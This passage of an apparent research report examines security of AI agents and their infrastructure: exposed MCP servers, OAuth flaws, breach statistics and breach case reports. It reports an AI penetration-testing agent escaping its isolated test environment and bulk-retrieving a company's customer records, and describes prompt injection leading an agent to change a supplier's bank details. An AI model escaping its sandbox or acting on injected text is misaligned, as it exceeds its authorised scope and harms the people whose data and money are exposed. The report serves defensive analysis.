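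*SkillScope* (2026) directly measured excess authority in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Its software compared what each skill does with what the user's task requires, and confirmed excess privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or just under 10%. The paper calls the problem widespread, though the software confirmed no excess in the other 90%. The figures describe skills as published, and an operator could give an agent more or less authority.

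Reports from AI companies are more reassuring. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, Anthropic found that 80% of agent actions through its programming interface came from agents with some form of safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% were irreversible. But Anthropic was assessing use of its own product, and "some form of safeguard" could mean anything from a narrow permission to a person who approves each step. Even 0.8% of a very large number of actions can include many emails and payments.

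Safeguards in commercial products also vary in quality. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended to offer users a choice between constant permission requests and an AI guardrail. Constant requests encourage the reflexive approval that NIST's specialists warned about. The guardrail relies on another model to judge whether an action is acceptable, and users could not always control it.

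In the survey of agent builders that Stein cites, 68% said they restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes. Such a limit controls how long an agent runs but not how much authority it has. A ten-step limit would not have stopped the clerk's agent, which needed only one call to change the supplier's bank details.

### Finding servers on the open internet

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where outsiders can't connect to them directly. Others run remotely, and anyone who finds the address can try to connect. Two studies in 2026 searched for these remote servers and tested them.

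The larger study is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They queried FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet, for text typical of MCP. The search returned 28,715 addresses. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and counted the 7,973 that replied correctly as live servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found one mistake. Later papers that give the figure of 7,973 take it from this study.

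Of these servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication. Another 2,428 used OAuth, and 2,312 used a fixed token or key.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers but did not report its size. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one belonged to a company that had meant it for internal use. Anyone who connected to it could search more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

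### Testing the servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues next tested the OAuth implementations of 119 servers, about 5% of the 2,428, and found at least one flaw in each. They started with the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets an application unknown to the server register and get an identifier. They then removed duplicates and servers they could not test. The servers they could not test included 316 behind strict company access controls, and these may well have been among the best protected.

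The most common flaw, present in 114 of the 119, is that the server does not check the web address to which it sends the result of a login. An attacker registers an application with the server, gives their own address as the destination, and sends the victim a link to the server's genuine login page. If the victim logs in and approves the request, the server sends a one-time code to the attacker's address, and the attacker can exchange the code for a token to the victim's account.

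A victim therefore has to click the link and approve the request. A careful victim might notice the strange destination, but 72 of the 119 servers did not show it on the approval page. Also, 81 servers did not properly enforce PKCE, a check that ties the code to the application that started the login so that a thief can't use a stolen code.

The researchers confirmed 325 flaws in all, nine of which received identifiers in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. They used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's.

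Poor OAuth implementation clearly predates MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite a test of 100 OAuth providers on the ordinary web, published in 2022, in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attackers could bypass PKCE at 43% of those that supported it. The two studies used different tests, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. MCP adds a need for many unfamiliar applications to connect, which makes open registration attractive to developers.

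### Attacking the servers' tools

Zhou and colleagues tested how servers admit callers, while *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested how the servers' tools handle hostile input. Padilla, an independent researcher, collected addresses from eleven sources, including package registries and public records of website certificates, and confirmed 640 servers in four searches in July 2026. Padilla then ran a purpose-built testing program against 414 of them and checked its strongest findings by hand.

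The result was 68 vulnerabilities, registered as security advisories on GitHub. By the time the paper appeared, 19 were public and 49 were still under embargo to give maintainers time to fix them. The published cases include these:

- A server for searching documents passed the user's query straight into a database command. A standard SQL injection string made it return far more than it should have.
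- A document-processing server would fetch any web address it received. When Padilla gave it the internal address from which cloud machines obtain their credentials, the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. Padilla inferred from the delay that the server could reach that address, but did not retrieve any credentials.
- A third server inserted users' text into the standing instructions for a language model, so a caller could write new instructions.

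The first two are familiar web flaws. The second is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch something the attacker can't reach. Only the third depends on a language model.

Padilla reports that 91.8% of the audited servers lacked OAuth, and at one point calls this a "rate of unauthenticated servers". That label is misleading, because a server without OAuth may still require a key or a fixed token. The one search that counted servers with no credential requirement at all found 106 among 464, or 23%.

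The way Padilla chose servers probably also inflated the 91.8%. Padilla did not run the full tests on servers that answered the first message with an authentication error. A server protected by OAuth normally returns that error to a client without credentials, so this probably excluded many OAuth servers before Padilla counted how many used OAuth.

Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands and required no authentication. The count is based on the tools' names, descriptions and declared inputs, supplemented at most by harmless test commands, and one server may contribute many tools. But a single working tool could give a stranger control of the machine it runs on.

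Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) had gone three days later. Padilla attributes this mainly to experiments and temporary deployments. Only nine of the 41 servers rated critical had gone. This could mean that the riskiest servers support real work, though the number is small.

The turnover helps explain why totals differ so much. Censys, another company that indexes the internet, found about 21,000 MCP addresses in May 2026, compared with 7,973 and 640 in the two studies. None of these counts includes servers on private company networks, which probably hold much of the valuable data. Neither study looked for evidence that intruders had used the flaws it found.

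Source code analysis can cover servers that scans can't reach, but when automated it tends to overstate the danger. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran analysis software on 222 popular server projects written in Python, and it flagged at least one weakness in 191 of them (86%). Missing authorisation accounted for 30% of the 15,962 alerts, and missing authentication for 15%. The alerts are not confirmed flaws. For example, a server that runs only on its user's own machine may not need a login, because the operating system already controls who can use it.

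### Old bugs in new software

Catalogues of reported vulnerabilities contain fewer cases, but someone has examined each one. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the CVE list for records up to February 2026 that mentioned MCP and found 119. In most of them, the initials stood for something else, such as a chip component. Removing these, along with duplicates and incomplete records, left 24 vulnerabilities.

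Shi and colleagues searched a related government database in the same month and added reports from the GitHub pages of the 100 popular servers they studied. They counted 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. The two catalogues overlap, so their totals should not be added.

| Type of flaw | He and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection: input runs as an operating-system command | 7 | 27 |
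| Path traversal: a file path leads outside the permitted folder | 5 | 9 |
| Other ways to run an attacker's code | 4 | 2 |
| Unauthorised access | 2 | 6 |
| DNS rebinding: a web page reaches a server on the visitor's own machine | 2 | 4 |
| Server-side request forgery | 0 | 3 |
| SQL injection | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 53 |

Almost all of these are ordinary bugs. In Shi and colleagues' catalogue, 43 of the 53 (81%) arise because a server passes input into a sensitive operation without proper checks, and the other ten are also of types that predate language-model agents. He and colleagues trace 18 of their 24 cases to poor input checking, and their "other" row includes a hard-coded password and a cross-site scripting flaw, both standard web problems.

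Until a fix in December 2025, Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to source code, passed some of its tools' inputs to Git's command line without cleaning them. An attacker with a connection to the server could exploit this old kind of bug directly, as with any web application, but could also use prompt injection to make an agent send the harmful input. The same fix by the developer stops both attacks and does not require a solution to prompt injection.

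He and colleagues report that 21 of their 24 vulnerabilities (87.5%) are rated critical or high severity. They suggest that servers' broad access to files and databases makes a flaw more damaging, but warn that the sample is small and depends on what people chose to report. Researchers have more reason to report a serious flaw than a trivial one. A high rating describes potential damage and does not show that anyone has exploited the flaw.

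Conclusions about the typical MCP vulnerability also depend partly on how each team filtered its records. Shi and colleagues accepted 35 flaws in open-source servers alone. From almost the same number of database records, He and colleagues accepted 11 flaws in servers, with the rest in client applications and development kits. Both teams found command injection to be the most common type.

Neither catalogue can show that agent-specific attacks are rare. A vulnerability record usually describes a fault in one product that its developer can correct. Prompt injection can work without such a fault, as the invoice task showed, so it fits this format poorly.

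Maintainers who fixed a reported flaw in Shi and colleagues' catalogue took 37 days on average. Flaws that were still unfixed when the study ended had been public for an average of 92 days. Four of the 41 fixes the researchers examined did not fully work.

Servers also inherit flaws from the software libraries they are built on. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) tested 52 known flaws in open-source software that agent tools use, running each through a complete agent task. In 51 cases the flaw affected security, for example by reading a forbidden file or changing something outside the agent. The researchers built each input to trigger the flaw, so the results do not show how often these effects would occur in normal use.

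They then traced how far each effect travelled. In 32 of the 51 cases, it reached the text that the model reads. A path traversal bug, for example, could put the contents of a private file into the model's input, where they might influence its next step or end up in an email. In 15 cases, the effect reached the tool's reply, but the host application removed it before the model could see it, often by redacting text. In the other four, it never entered the reply. Even when the effect doesn't reach the model, the tool may already have opened the file or changed the record.

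## Breach statistics: where intrusions begin

Server scans and vulnerability catalogues list flaws that attackers could exploit. Evidence of what intruders actually use comes mostly from companies that investigate break-ins, and some of these companies publish yearly counts. If attackers had moved from web applications to agents, those counts should show attacks on web applications falling.

### How Verizon and Mandiant gather their cases

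Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations, including incident response firms, law enforcement agencies and insurance brokers, supplied cases. Verizon, a telecommunications company, added its own investigations and publicly disclosed incidents. The report counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data.

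Verizon's analysis of how breaches began leaves out errors and insider misuse. Attackers started 31% of the remaining breaches by exploiting a software vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Credential abuse, previously the most common starting point, fell from 22% to 13%. Part of that fall is because Verizon now lists pretexting separately. In pretexting, an attacker tells the victim a false story in a live conversation, often by phone. Under the old categories, credential abuse would have been 16%.

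*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, during 2025. The sample includes only organisations that learned of an intrusion and brought in Mandiant, so it probably leans towards serious attacks on organisations that can afford the help.

| How the intrusion began | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
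| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | 10% at most |
| Phishing | 16% (email or text) | 6% (email) |
| Live deception | 6% (pretexting) | 11% (voice phishing) |
| Earlier compromise, often by another group | – | 10% |

Stolen credentials started at most 10% of intrusions in Mandiant's data, because they fall outside the top three causes and Kutscher ranks earlier compromise third at 10%. The 9% figure in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) is the share of malware families that steal credentials, not the share of intrusions that began with stolen credentials.

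### Why the percentages don't add up

One intrusion can appear in both reports, so adding Verizon's percentages to Mandiant's would count some cases twice. Adding percentages within Verizon's report can also count cases more than once.

Verizon found that third parties played a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30%. The third party may be a vendor that supplied a flawed product, stored the victim's data or had a connection to the victim's network. Verizon puts most of its simple exploitation cases under flawed products. Because the 48% describes business relationships and the 31% for exploitation describes the attacker's first step, a breach through an unpatched program bought from a vendor can count towards both.

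Credential abuse was the first step in 13% of breaches but occurred at some point in 39%, more than any other method on Verizon's list. An intruder who gets in by exploiting a flaw may later use an employee's password.

Year-on-year comparisons also need care because the sample has nearly doubled. The previous edition covered 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Verizon expanded its bulk collection of cases from public extortion and espionage campaigns. These campaigns often use one flaw against many victims, so the expansion may have exaggerated the rise in exploitation. In Mandiant's cases, by contrast, exploits have been the most common way in for six years running.

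### Web applications or network devices

"Exploitation" covers flaws in VPN gateways, firewalls and other network devices as well as in web applications, so the 31% does not measure attacks on web applications.

The most direct estimate comes from the previous edition of Verizon's report. In that edition, 42% of the exploited vulnerabilities affected web applications, according to DomainTools (2025), a company that contributed data to it. If that proportion held a year later, flaws in web applications would have started about 13% of breaches, roughly the same share as credential abuse. This estimate is rough because it applies one year's proportion to another year's total.

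The 2026 edition also records which assets each breach affected. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) summarises the edition's charts, in which web applications account for 54% and network devices for 5%. The figures come from separate charts, one of specific assets and one of broad classes, and both include breaches that began with a stolen password. Web applications are therefore still common targets, but the figures don't measure how often a flaw in one let the intruder in. The share for network devices rose from 1.5% a year earlier under the same coding rules.

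Where intrusions begin also depends on the attacker. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that 40% of the vulnerabilities that China-linked groups exploited in 2025 were in edge devices, which connect an organisation's network to the internet. Kutscher also describes espionage groups entering and staying in VPNs and routers, which rarely run monitoring software.

Verizon recorded about 2,200 "basic web application attacks", a category for simple attacks with few further steps, in both its previous sample (18% of 12,195 breaches) and its larger new one (10%). The share fell because Verizon added many more breaches of other kinds, so the fall is not evidence that attackers are moving away from web applications. Nor has the share declined steadily, since it was 9% in the 2024 edition. More elaborate attacks that start in a web application can fall under "system intrusion", which grew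 from 53% to 61% of breaches.

Slow patching is a more likely cause of the rise in exploitation than AI agents are. The US government keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. In 2025, the median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 of these to fix, up from 11. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them, down from 38%, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The data also predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026).

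### Counts from the first half of 2026

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* has the newest broad count, covering July 2025 to June 2026. CrowdStrike sells software that monitors its customers' computers and cloud accounts, and its analysts search that data for intruders.

In earlier editions, CrowdStrike counted only interactive intrusions, in which a person works inside the victim's systems by hand. It now also counts automated attacks. The total rose by about 4%, after a 27% rise the year before, but the change of method makes the two rates hard to compare. If CrowdStrike did not recount the earlier year to include automated attacks, interactive intrusions may even have fallen.

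Web applications remained a target in this period. Two China-linked groups launched attacks within 24 hours of researchers disclosing React2Shell, a flaw in widely used software for building websites. CrowdStrike (2026), in a blog post about the report, counts more than 80 victims in four days.

The report's most quoted figure about agents is 2.5, and accounts of it differ. According to CrowdStrike's press release (2026), detection leads triggered by AI agents "grew at 2.5x the rate" of those triggered by people. A lead is an event that an analyst may want to examine. If the figure compares growth rates, agents' leads might have grown by 25% while people's grew by 10%, and agents could still account for very few leads.

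The report gives the figure as a ratio, with agents' leads "now tracking at 2.5x the rate of human-triggered leads", or five from agents for every two from people. The blog post also gives a ratio, and Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) dates the figure to the first quarter of 2026. The press release is wrong on this point.

SecurityBrief US attributes the ratio to the wide use of coding agents, which can look like intruders when they list files and run scripts for their users. CrowdStrike warns that these tools make malicious activity harder to pick out. The ratio doesn't show that agents cause or suffer more attacks than people do, because few leads result in alerts. CrowdStrike's systems produce about 14 million leads a day, and its analysts send customers about 36,000 alerts a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads.

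CrowdStrike does have evidence that intruders target AI systems. In a separate report on 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) describes attackers injecting malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations. In May 2026, an intruder with a long-lived key to a victim's cloud account gave themselves administrator rights and sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes, probably to resell access to the models at the victim's expense. Although access to AI models is a new target, intruders have long used leaked keys to get into cloud accounts.

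Some of the fastest growth was in attacks on authorisation that don't need an AI agent. CrowdStrike reported that monthly attempts at device code phishing rose fifteenfold in six months. This attack abuses an OAuth procedure in which a user approves a login by typing a short code into a web page. The attacker starts a login and persuades the victim to enter the attacker's code on the genuine page. Once the victim passes every security check, the attacker receives the access token. CrowdStrike counted attempts and gave no starting number, so the increase can't be converted into a share of intrusions.

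### Attackers' agents make old targets cheaper

Attackers also use AI agents. For Verizon's report, Anthropic analysed 793 malicious actors it had caught using its AI models between March 2025 and February 2026. The median actor sought help with about 15 attack techniques. Of the techniques for getting into a victim's systems, 44% involved phishing and 32% exploiting vulnerabilities.

Few of these techniques were unusual. The median technique already had 55 known hacking tools or malicious programs that could carry it out, and fewer than 2.5% of them had one or none. Verizon concludes that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale familiar methods, though it warns that this judgement could soon be out of date. Anthropic could study only the people it caught, and more skilled attackers may be better at avoiding detection.

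Later reports describe the same pattern with more capable tools. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) covers an AI-powered framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Several hacking groups, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, have used ARTEX to speed up what they already did: mapping networks, attacking credentials and exploiting web applications.

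When attacks take less effort, more targets become worth trying, which matters for the supposed shift towards orchestration and authorisation systems. An agent can probe thousands of obscure sales tools that a person might not spend an afternoon on.

WorkOS, a company that sells login and authorisation software, had a tool that its sales and support staff used to look up customer accounts. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), a security researcher was using ARTEX to run cybersecurity benchmarks when the agent escaped its isolated test environment. It found the tool on the internet and first got in on 25 October. On 30 October it retrieved records in bulk, including contact details, account histories and excerpts from sales calls and support discussions.

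WorkOS names four gaps in the tool's protection:

- **Public exposure:** overly permissive settings made the tool's programming interface reachable from the internet.
- **A weak credential:** the interface accepted a predictable credential that developers had meant only for testing on their own machines.
- **No rate limit:** once inside, the agent could request records as fast as it liked.
- **Poor detection:** monitoring did not catch the first access, and the company found out five days later, when an employee noticed heavy use of a connected system.

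The company had moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger controls but had not yet moved this one. It believes the missing controls would have prevented the incident or limited the damage.

None of the four gaps involved an agent that WorkOS was running, and nobody manipulated a model through content it read. Although the attacker was of a new kind, the target was an ordinary web interface with a bad credential, and a human intruder could have used the same openings years ago.

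The incident also shows how hard it can be to classify attacks soon after they happen. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported signs of an AI-assisted attack framework and discussed the rise of attacks by agents. The researcher came forward after the notice was published, and WorkOS's security team and an independent forensics firm then matched the researcher's evidence to the company's logs. The researcher confirmed deleting the data without sharing it. If the researcher had not come forward, the case might have been counted as a criminal attack in breach statistics.

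Attackers have also used agents to attack authorisation systems. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. An application uses such a secret to prove its identity when it requests tokens, much as a person uses a password. Developers sometimes leave these secrets in public code by mistake. The attackers' agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the organisations that had connected those applications.

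Attackers can use secrets from any connected application, not just from an AI agent. Mascellino (2026), in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*, reports that the security company GitGuardian found 474 working leaked keys for GitHub applications, some with administrator access. People have searched public code for credentials for years, but an AI agent can also test what it finds and decide what to do next.

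Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published two weeks earlier, describes a campaign that combined several of these methods. A group called Storm-0940 used ARTEX to speed up a supply chain attack involving ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The attack led to the abuse of application credentials in customers' Microsoft 365 accounts.

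### Movement or addition

These breach statistics could mean that attackers are giving up on web applications because agents and their tokens offer an easier way in, or that they are adding agents to their targets while still attacking web applications.

Some changes in how attackers get in support the claim that attacks are moving away from web applications. A stolen token lets an intruder in without exploiting a software flaw. Kutscher describes attackers who steal keys and access tokens from software vendors and use them to take data from the vendors' customers. Device code phishing and voice phishing are growing quickly. Attackers have limited time, so those who work more on stealing tokens could work less on exploiting web flaws.

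The figures fit better with attackers adding orchestration and authorisation systems to their targets than with attackers moving away from web applications. A move should have reduced intrusions through web applications, but none of the three companies' reports shows a reduction. Exploiting vulnerabilities is the most common way in, according to both Verizon's and Mandiant's data. The number of basic web attacks in Verizon's sample held steady, and attackers used React2Shell to compromise dozens of victims within days. Attackers' own agents also weaken the argument that limited time forces a choice between targets, because a group that can automate its web attacks doesn't have to give them up to pursue tokens.

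The evidence that attackers are turning to authorisation systems is stronger than the evidence that they are turning to AI agents. Attackers have focused more on tokens, login procedures and application secrets, but most of these belong to ordinary software. The evidence on authorisation is also mixed, since credential abuse as a first step fell in Verizon's data under both the old and the new categories.

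The main weakness in this conclusion is that the data would not yet show a shift that began in mid-2026. Verizon's cases end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December, before the number of pull requests that agents drafted on GitHub rose about sixfold between March and September 2026. CrowdStrike's figures run to June 2026. Since then, there have been reports of individual incidents and campaigns, such as those from WorkOS and Microsoft, but no comparable count.

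### How a shift could hide in the categories

A shift could also go unnoticed because breach categories don't include agents. Verizon codes each case with VERIS, a standard vocabulary for describing the attacker, their actions, the assets affected and the resulting harm. Its main asset classes are servers, people, user devices, network devices and storage media. Verizon jokingly excludes AI chatbots from the "person" class. An analyst would probably record a compromised agent as the server or laptop it ran on.

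The VERIS categories of action fit no better. "Hacking" means getting around a security mechanism, and a "social" attack means deceiving a human. When the supplier's email led the clerk's agent to change the bank details, every mechanism worked as designed and the email deceived no human. One analyst might still call this hacking, while another might call it an error or a misuse of privileges, both of which Verizon leaves out of its figures on how breaches begin.

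The invoice fraud might not count as a breach, because Verizon requires confirmed disclosure of data and the agent disclosed none. The company would have lost money, but the fraud would be classed as an "incident", which the headline percentages exclude.

Thefts of tokens from a credential broker would appear in the data under older headings such as credential abuse or third-party involvement. In one campaign that Verizon describes, attackers stole customers' OAuth tokens from Salesloft's Drift application and used them to take data from Salesforce. Verizon classes the case by the victims' relationships with the two vendors, and would do so whether or not the application that held the tokens was an agent. The large rise in third-party breaches could therefore include some growth in attacks on agents' credentials, though flawed products and ordinary cloud accounts also contribute to it.

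Statistics on how intrusions begin also omit AI agents that an intruder misuses later. Mandiant found that QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program, checks infected machines for AI command-line tools. If it finds one, it gives the tool ready-made prompts to search for configuration files. An analyst would classify the intrusion by how QUIETVAULT got onto the machine, so the statistics would not include the victim's AI tool.

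A better breach record would include whether an agent held the credential, whether outside text prompted the agent's action, and which component allowed the call. Investigators could fill in these fields only if the logs recorded the agent separately from its user, which they don't when the agent impersonates the user.

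## Case reports: theft of credentials held for agents

Companies often publish accounts of their breaches, with details that yearly counts leave out. Between August 2025 and November 2026, companies disclosed five breaches of services that held credentials for agents or other AI tools. The companies know the most about what happened, but they have reasons to present the intruder as exceptionally skilled and the damage as contained.

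### Composio

Composio is a credential broker that developers use to connect their agents to people's accounts on GitHub, Gmail, Slack and other services. It also runs the agents' tool calls on its own servers. It calls each stored link between a user and a service a "connection".

On 21 May 2026, Composio disclosed that an attacker had broken into its internal systems. According to Composio (2026), the attack went like this:

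1. The attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns that a language model had generated. One of them gave the attacker a foothold in an internal agentic tool, which monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported failures in its connectors, the software that links it to each outside service.
2. Through this tool, the attacker gained elevated access to the automated systems that repair connectors.
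3. The attacker registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox where Composio executes tool calls.
4. After further steps, the attacker could run any code in that sandbox.

This was an attack on the orchestration layer. The monitoring tool was mainly meant to watch and report, but it gave the attacker a way into systems with the authority to make changes. Composio has not said whether the attacker manipulated the tool's model with text or exploited an ordinary bug in the software around it.

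The attacker also abused Gmail tokens belonging to some of Composio's employees. Some of the company's secondary systems used magic-link login, which emails the user a login link, so anyone who could read the mailbox could get in. Kapoor (2026), in *The Composio Breach*, an article for the security vendor Material Security, presents one compromised Gmail token as the key to the whole breach. According to Composio's bulletin, which describes the Gmail tokens separately, the attacker first got in through the monitoring tool. The attacker then abused the tokens from Composio's staging system, a version of the service for testing, which suggests that the attacker was already inside by then.

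The bulletin lists 5,042 leaked connections, of which 5,001 were to GitHub. Composio marks 19 of the other 41 as its own test accounts. One of the GitHub tokens was also internal and gave access to Composio's production code. Staff obfuscated the code to stop the attacker from studying it for further weaknesses, and took the customer dashboard offline while they did so.

A further 5,241 API keys were in a cache that the attacker "likely had access to", so their theft is probable but unconfirmed. Customers' programs use these keys to identify themselves to Composio, and one key may cover many users' connections. Before the breach, a customer could turn off the "mask secrets" setting and read users' access tokens through Composio's API. Composio has since hidden the tokens regardless of the setting. Kapoor adds the API keys to the GitHub connections to get "10,242 doors", but this total combines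 confirmed leaks with unconfirmed ones and counts a key that may cover many accounts the same as a single account.

Composio says the 5,042 leaked connections were about 0.3% of its active total, which implies that this one broker held roughly 1.7 million active connections. Because 0.3% is rounded, the true total could be from 1.4 million to 2 million.

The bulletin does not explain how staff noticed the intruder. It advises customers to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May, so the attacker may have had about eight hours to use the tokens.

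Composio revoked every user's GitHub token, then cancelled what it could across about 100 services. It deleted all API keys created before late on 22 May and asked more than 50 outside providers to look for exposed credentials. Some credentials were beyond its reach:

- Google refused to revoke certain tokens, such as those for applications that a company's administrator had approved, even though the tokens still worked.
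- Composio could not cancel most of the API keys that users had obtained from other services and stored with it. The users had to replace these themselves.
- Deleting a connection in Composio did not necessarily cancel the token at the other end.

Composio could not revoke a small share of connections, which it estimates at under 5%. If that is a share of all active connections, it could amount to tens of thousands.

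Many of the people who had to act were customers of Composio's customers and may never have heard of Composio. Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* reports that Composio first indicated to one client that it was unaffected and then, late on 23 May, recommended that all users reset their connected accounts. Another client, Mintlify, disabled the affected features and tried to revoke its own customers' credentials. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports no effect on Hyperagent's systems or code, but the company still had to tell its customers how to secure their accounts.

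### Context.ai and Vercel

A month earlier, an attacker had entered the internal systems of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, through an outside AI tool that one employee had signed up for. The tool was AI Office Suite, which Context.ai launched for consumers in June 2025. Its agents helped build documents and spreadsheets, and could act in a user's other applications.

According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up for Context.ai with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai. Vercel's settings for Google Workspace, which holds a company's mail and files, appear to have let the employee approve this broad access.

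Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the theft to Context.ai, where a credential-stealing program called Lumma Stealer infected an employee's computer in about February 2026. The employee had reportedly downloaded cheat scripts for the game Roblox. In March, the attacker entered Context.ai's environment on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and stole OAuth tokens, including the Vercel employee's.

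According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used that access to take over the employee's Workspace account and then their Vercel account. The attacker then reached internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables, the settings that a hosting platform passes to a program when it runs. These often include database passwords and API keys. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 of them, so one exposed project could give access to several other systems.

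Vercel's customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading it back later, but this was off by default. The attacker obtained only unmarked variables. Trend Micro says these were stored unencrypted, but Vercel says the attacker decrypted them. Encryption did not protect the variables because the attacker had reached systems that could decrypt them.

Accounts differ on when the breach began. An earlier version of Trend Micro's article put the start around June 2024, which would have given the attacker about 22 months. The corrected version shortens this to two months. The tokens from AI Office Suite cannot have been available in June 2024, because the product launched a year later. Context.ai's statement dates the AWS intrusion to March and does not mention the February infection.

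Context.ai had noticed the March intrusion, hired CrowdStrike, informed one affected customer and shut down the AWS environment. It learned only in April, partly through information from Vercel, that the attacker had probably stolen OAuth tokens as well. Shutting down the environment would not by itself have revoked those tokens, because Google decides whether to accept them.

One Vercel customer said that OpenAI had alerted them on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, to a leaked API key that they kept only in Vercel. Trend Micro notes that this is a single public report and doesn't prove that Vercel knew of the breach then.

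Vercel told customers to replace every secret they had not marked as sensitive, and warned that deleting a project would not make its secrets safe. It closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after the disclosure.

### Salesloft Drift

The largest of the five breaches by number of organisations affected involved Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales and marketing. It happened before agents were as common as they are now. Companies connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift holds an OAuth token for each connection.

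An attacker had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to The Record, a security news site. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) traces the move into AWS to deployment secrets that Salesloft kept in GitHub. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft did not explain how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

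Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that, between about 8 and 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for more credentials, such as AWS keys and passwords. Google's researchers also found that the attacker had used tokens from a separate email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Only Workspace accounts that someone had connected to Drift were at risk, so the tokens' limits protected everyone else at those companies.

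On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that an application exchanges for new access tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attacker stole both kinds, so making the access tokens expire sooner would not have been enough to end the attacker's access.

The widely repeated figure of over 700 organisations comes from the same article. Google's researchers said that this many were "potentially" affected, but later articles often omit that qualification.

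### LiteLLM's leaked master key

LiteLLM's main product is a gateway, a program through which developers can send requests to many companies' AI models. The company also ran an experimental Agent Platform, whose coding agents opened pull requests on GitHub. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains how a leaked key to this platform led to a malicious release of the gateway.

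On 27 May 2026, a configuration file containing the platform's master key went into a public repository. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

Inside the platform, the attacker found the GitHub token that let the agents open pull requests. It belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had narrowed its scope. By compromising an experimental tool, the attacker therefore gained control of every repository. GitHub also treated the token as having passed two-factor authentication, so it did not require the extra login normally needed for sensitive changes.

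That evening, the attacker ran scripts in LiteLLM's build system to steal the tokens of two engineers, and deleted the records minutes later. On 21 October, the attacker tried to make the release system use a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". Strict approval rules blocked the change at first, but the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off.

A release normally required an engineer to start it and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve it. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier in the week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker did both with stolen tokens. Even the stricter rule would have given little protection because, as Wang points out, the owner's token could have removed it.

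The malicious version appeared on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, at about 11:40 UTC. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it 26 minutes later, according to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). PyPI quarantined it at 13:23.

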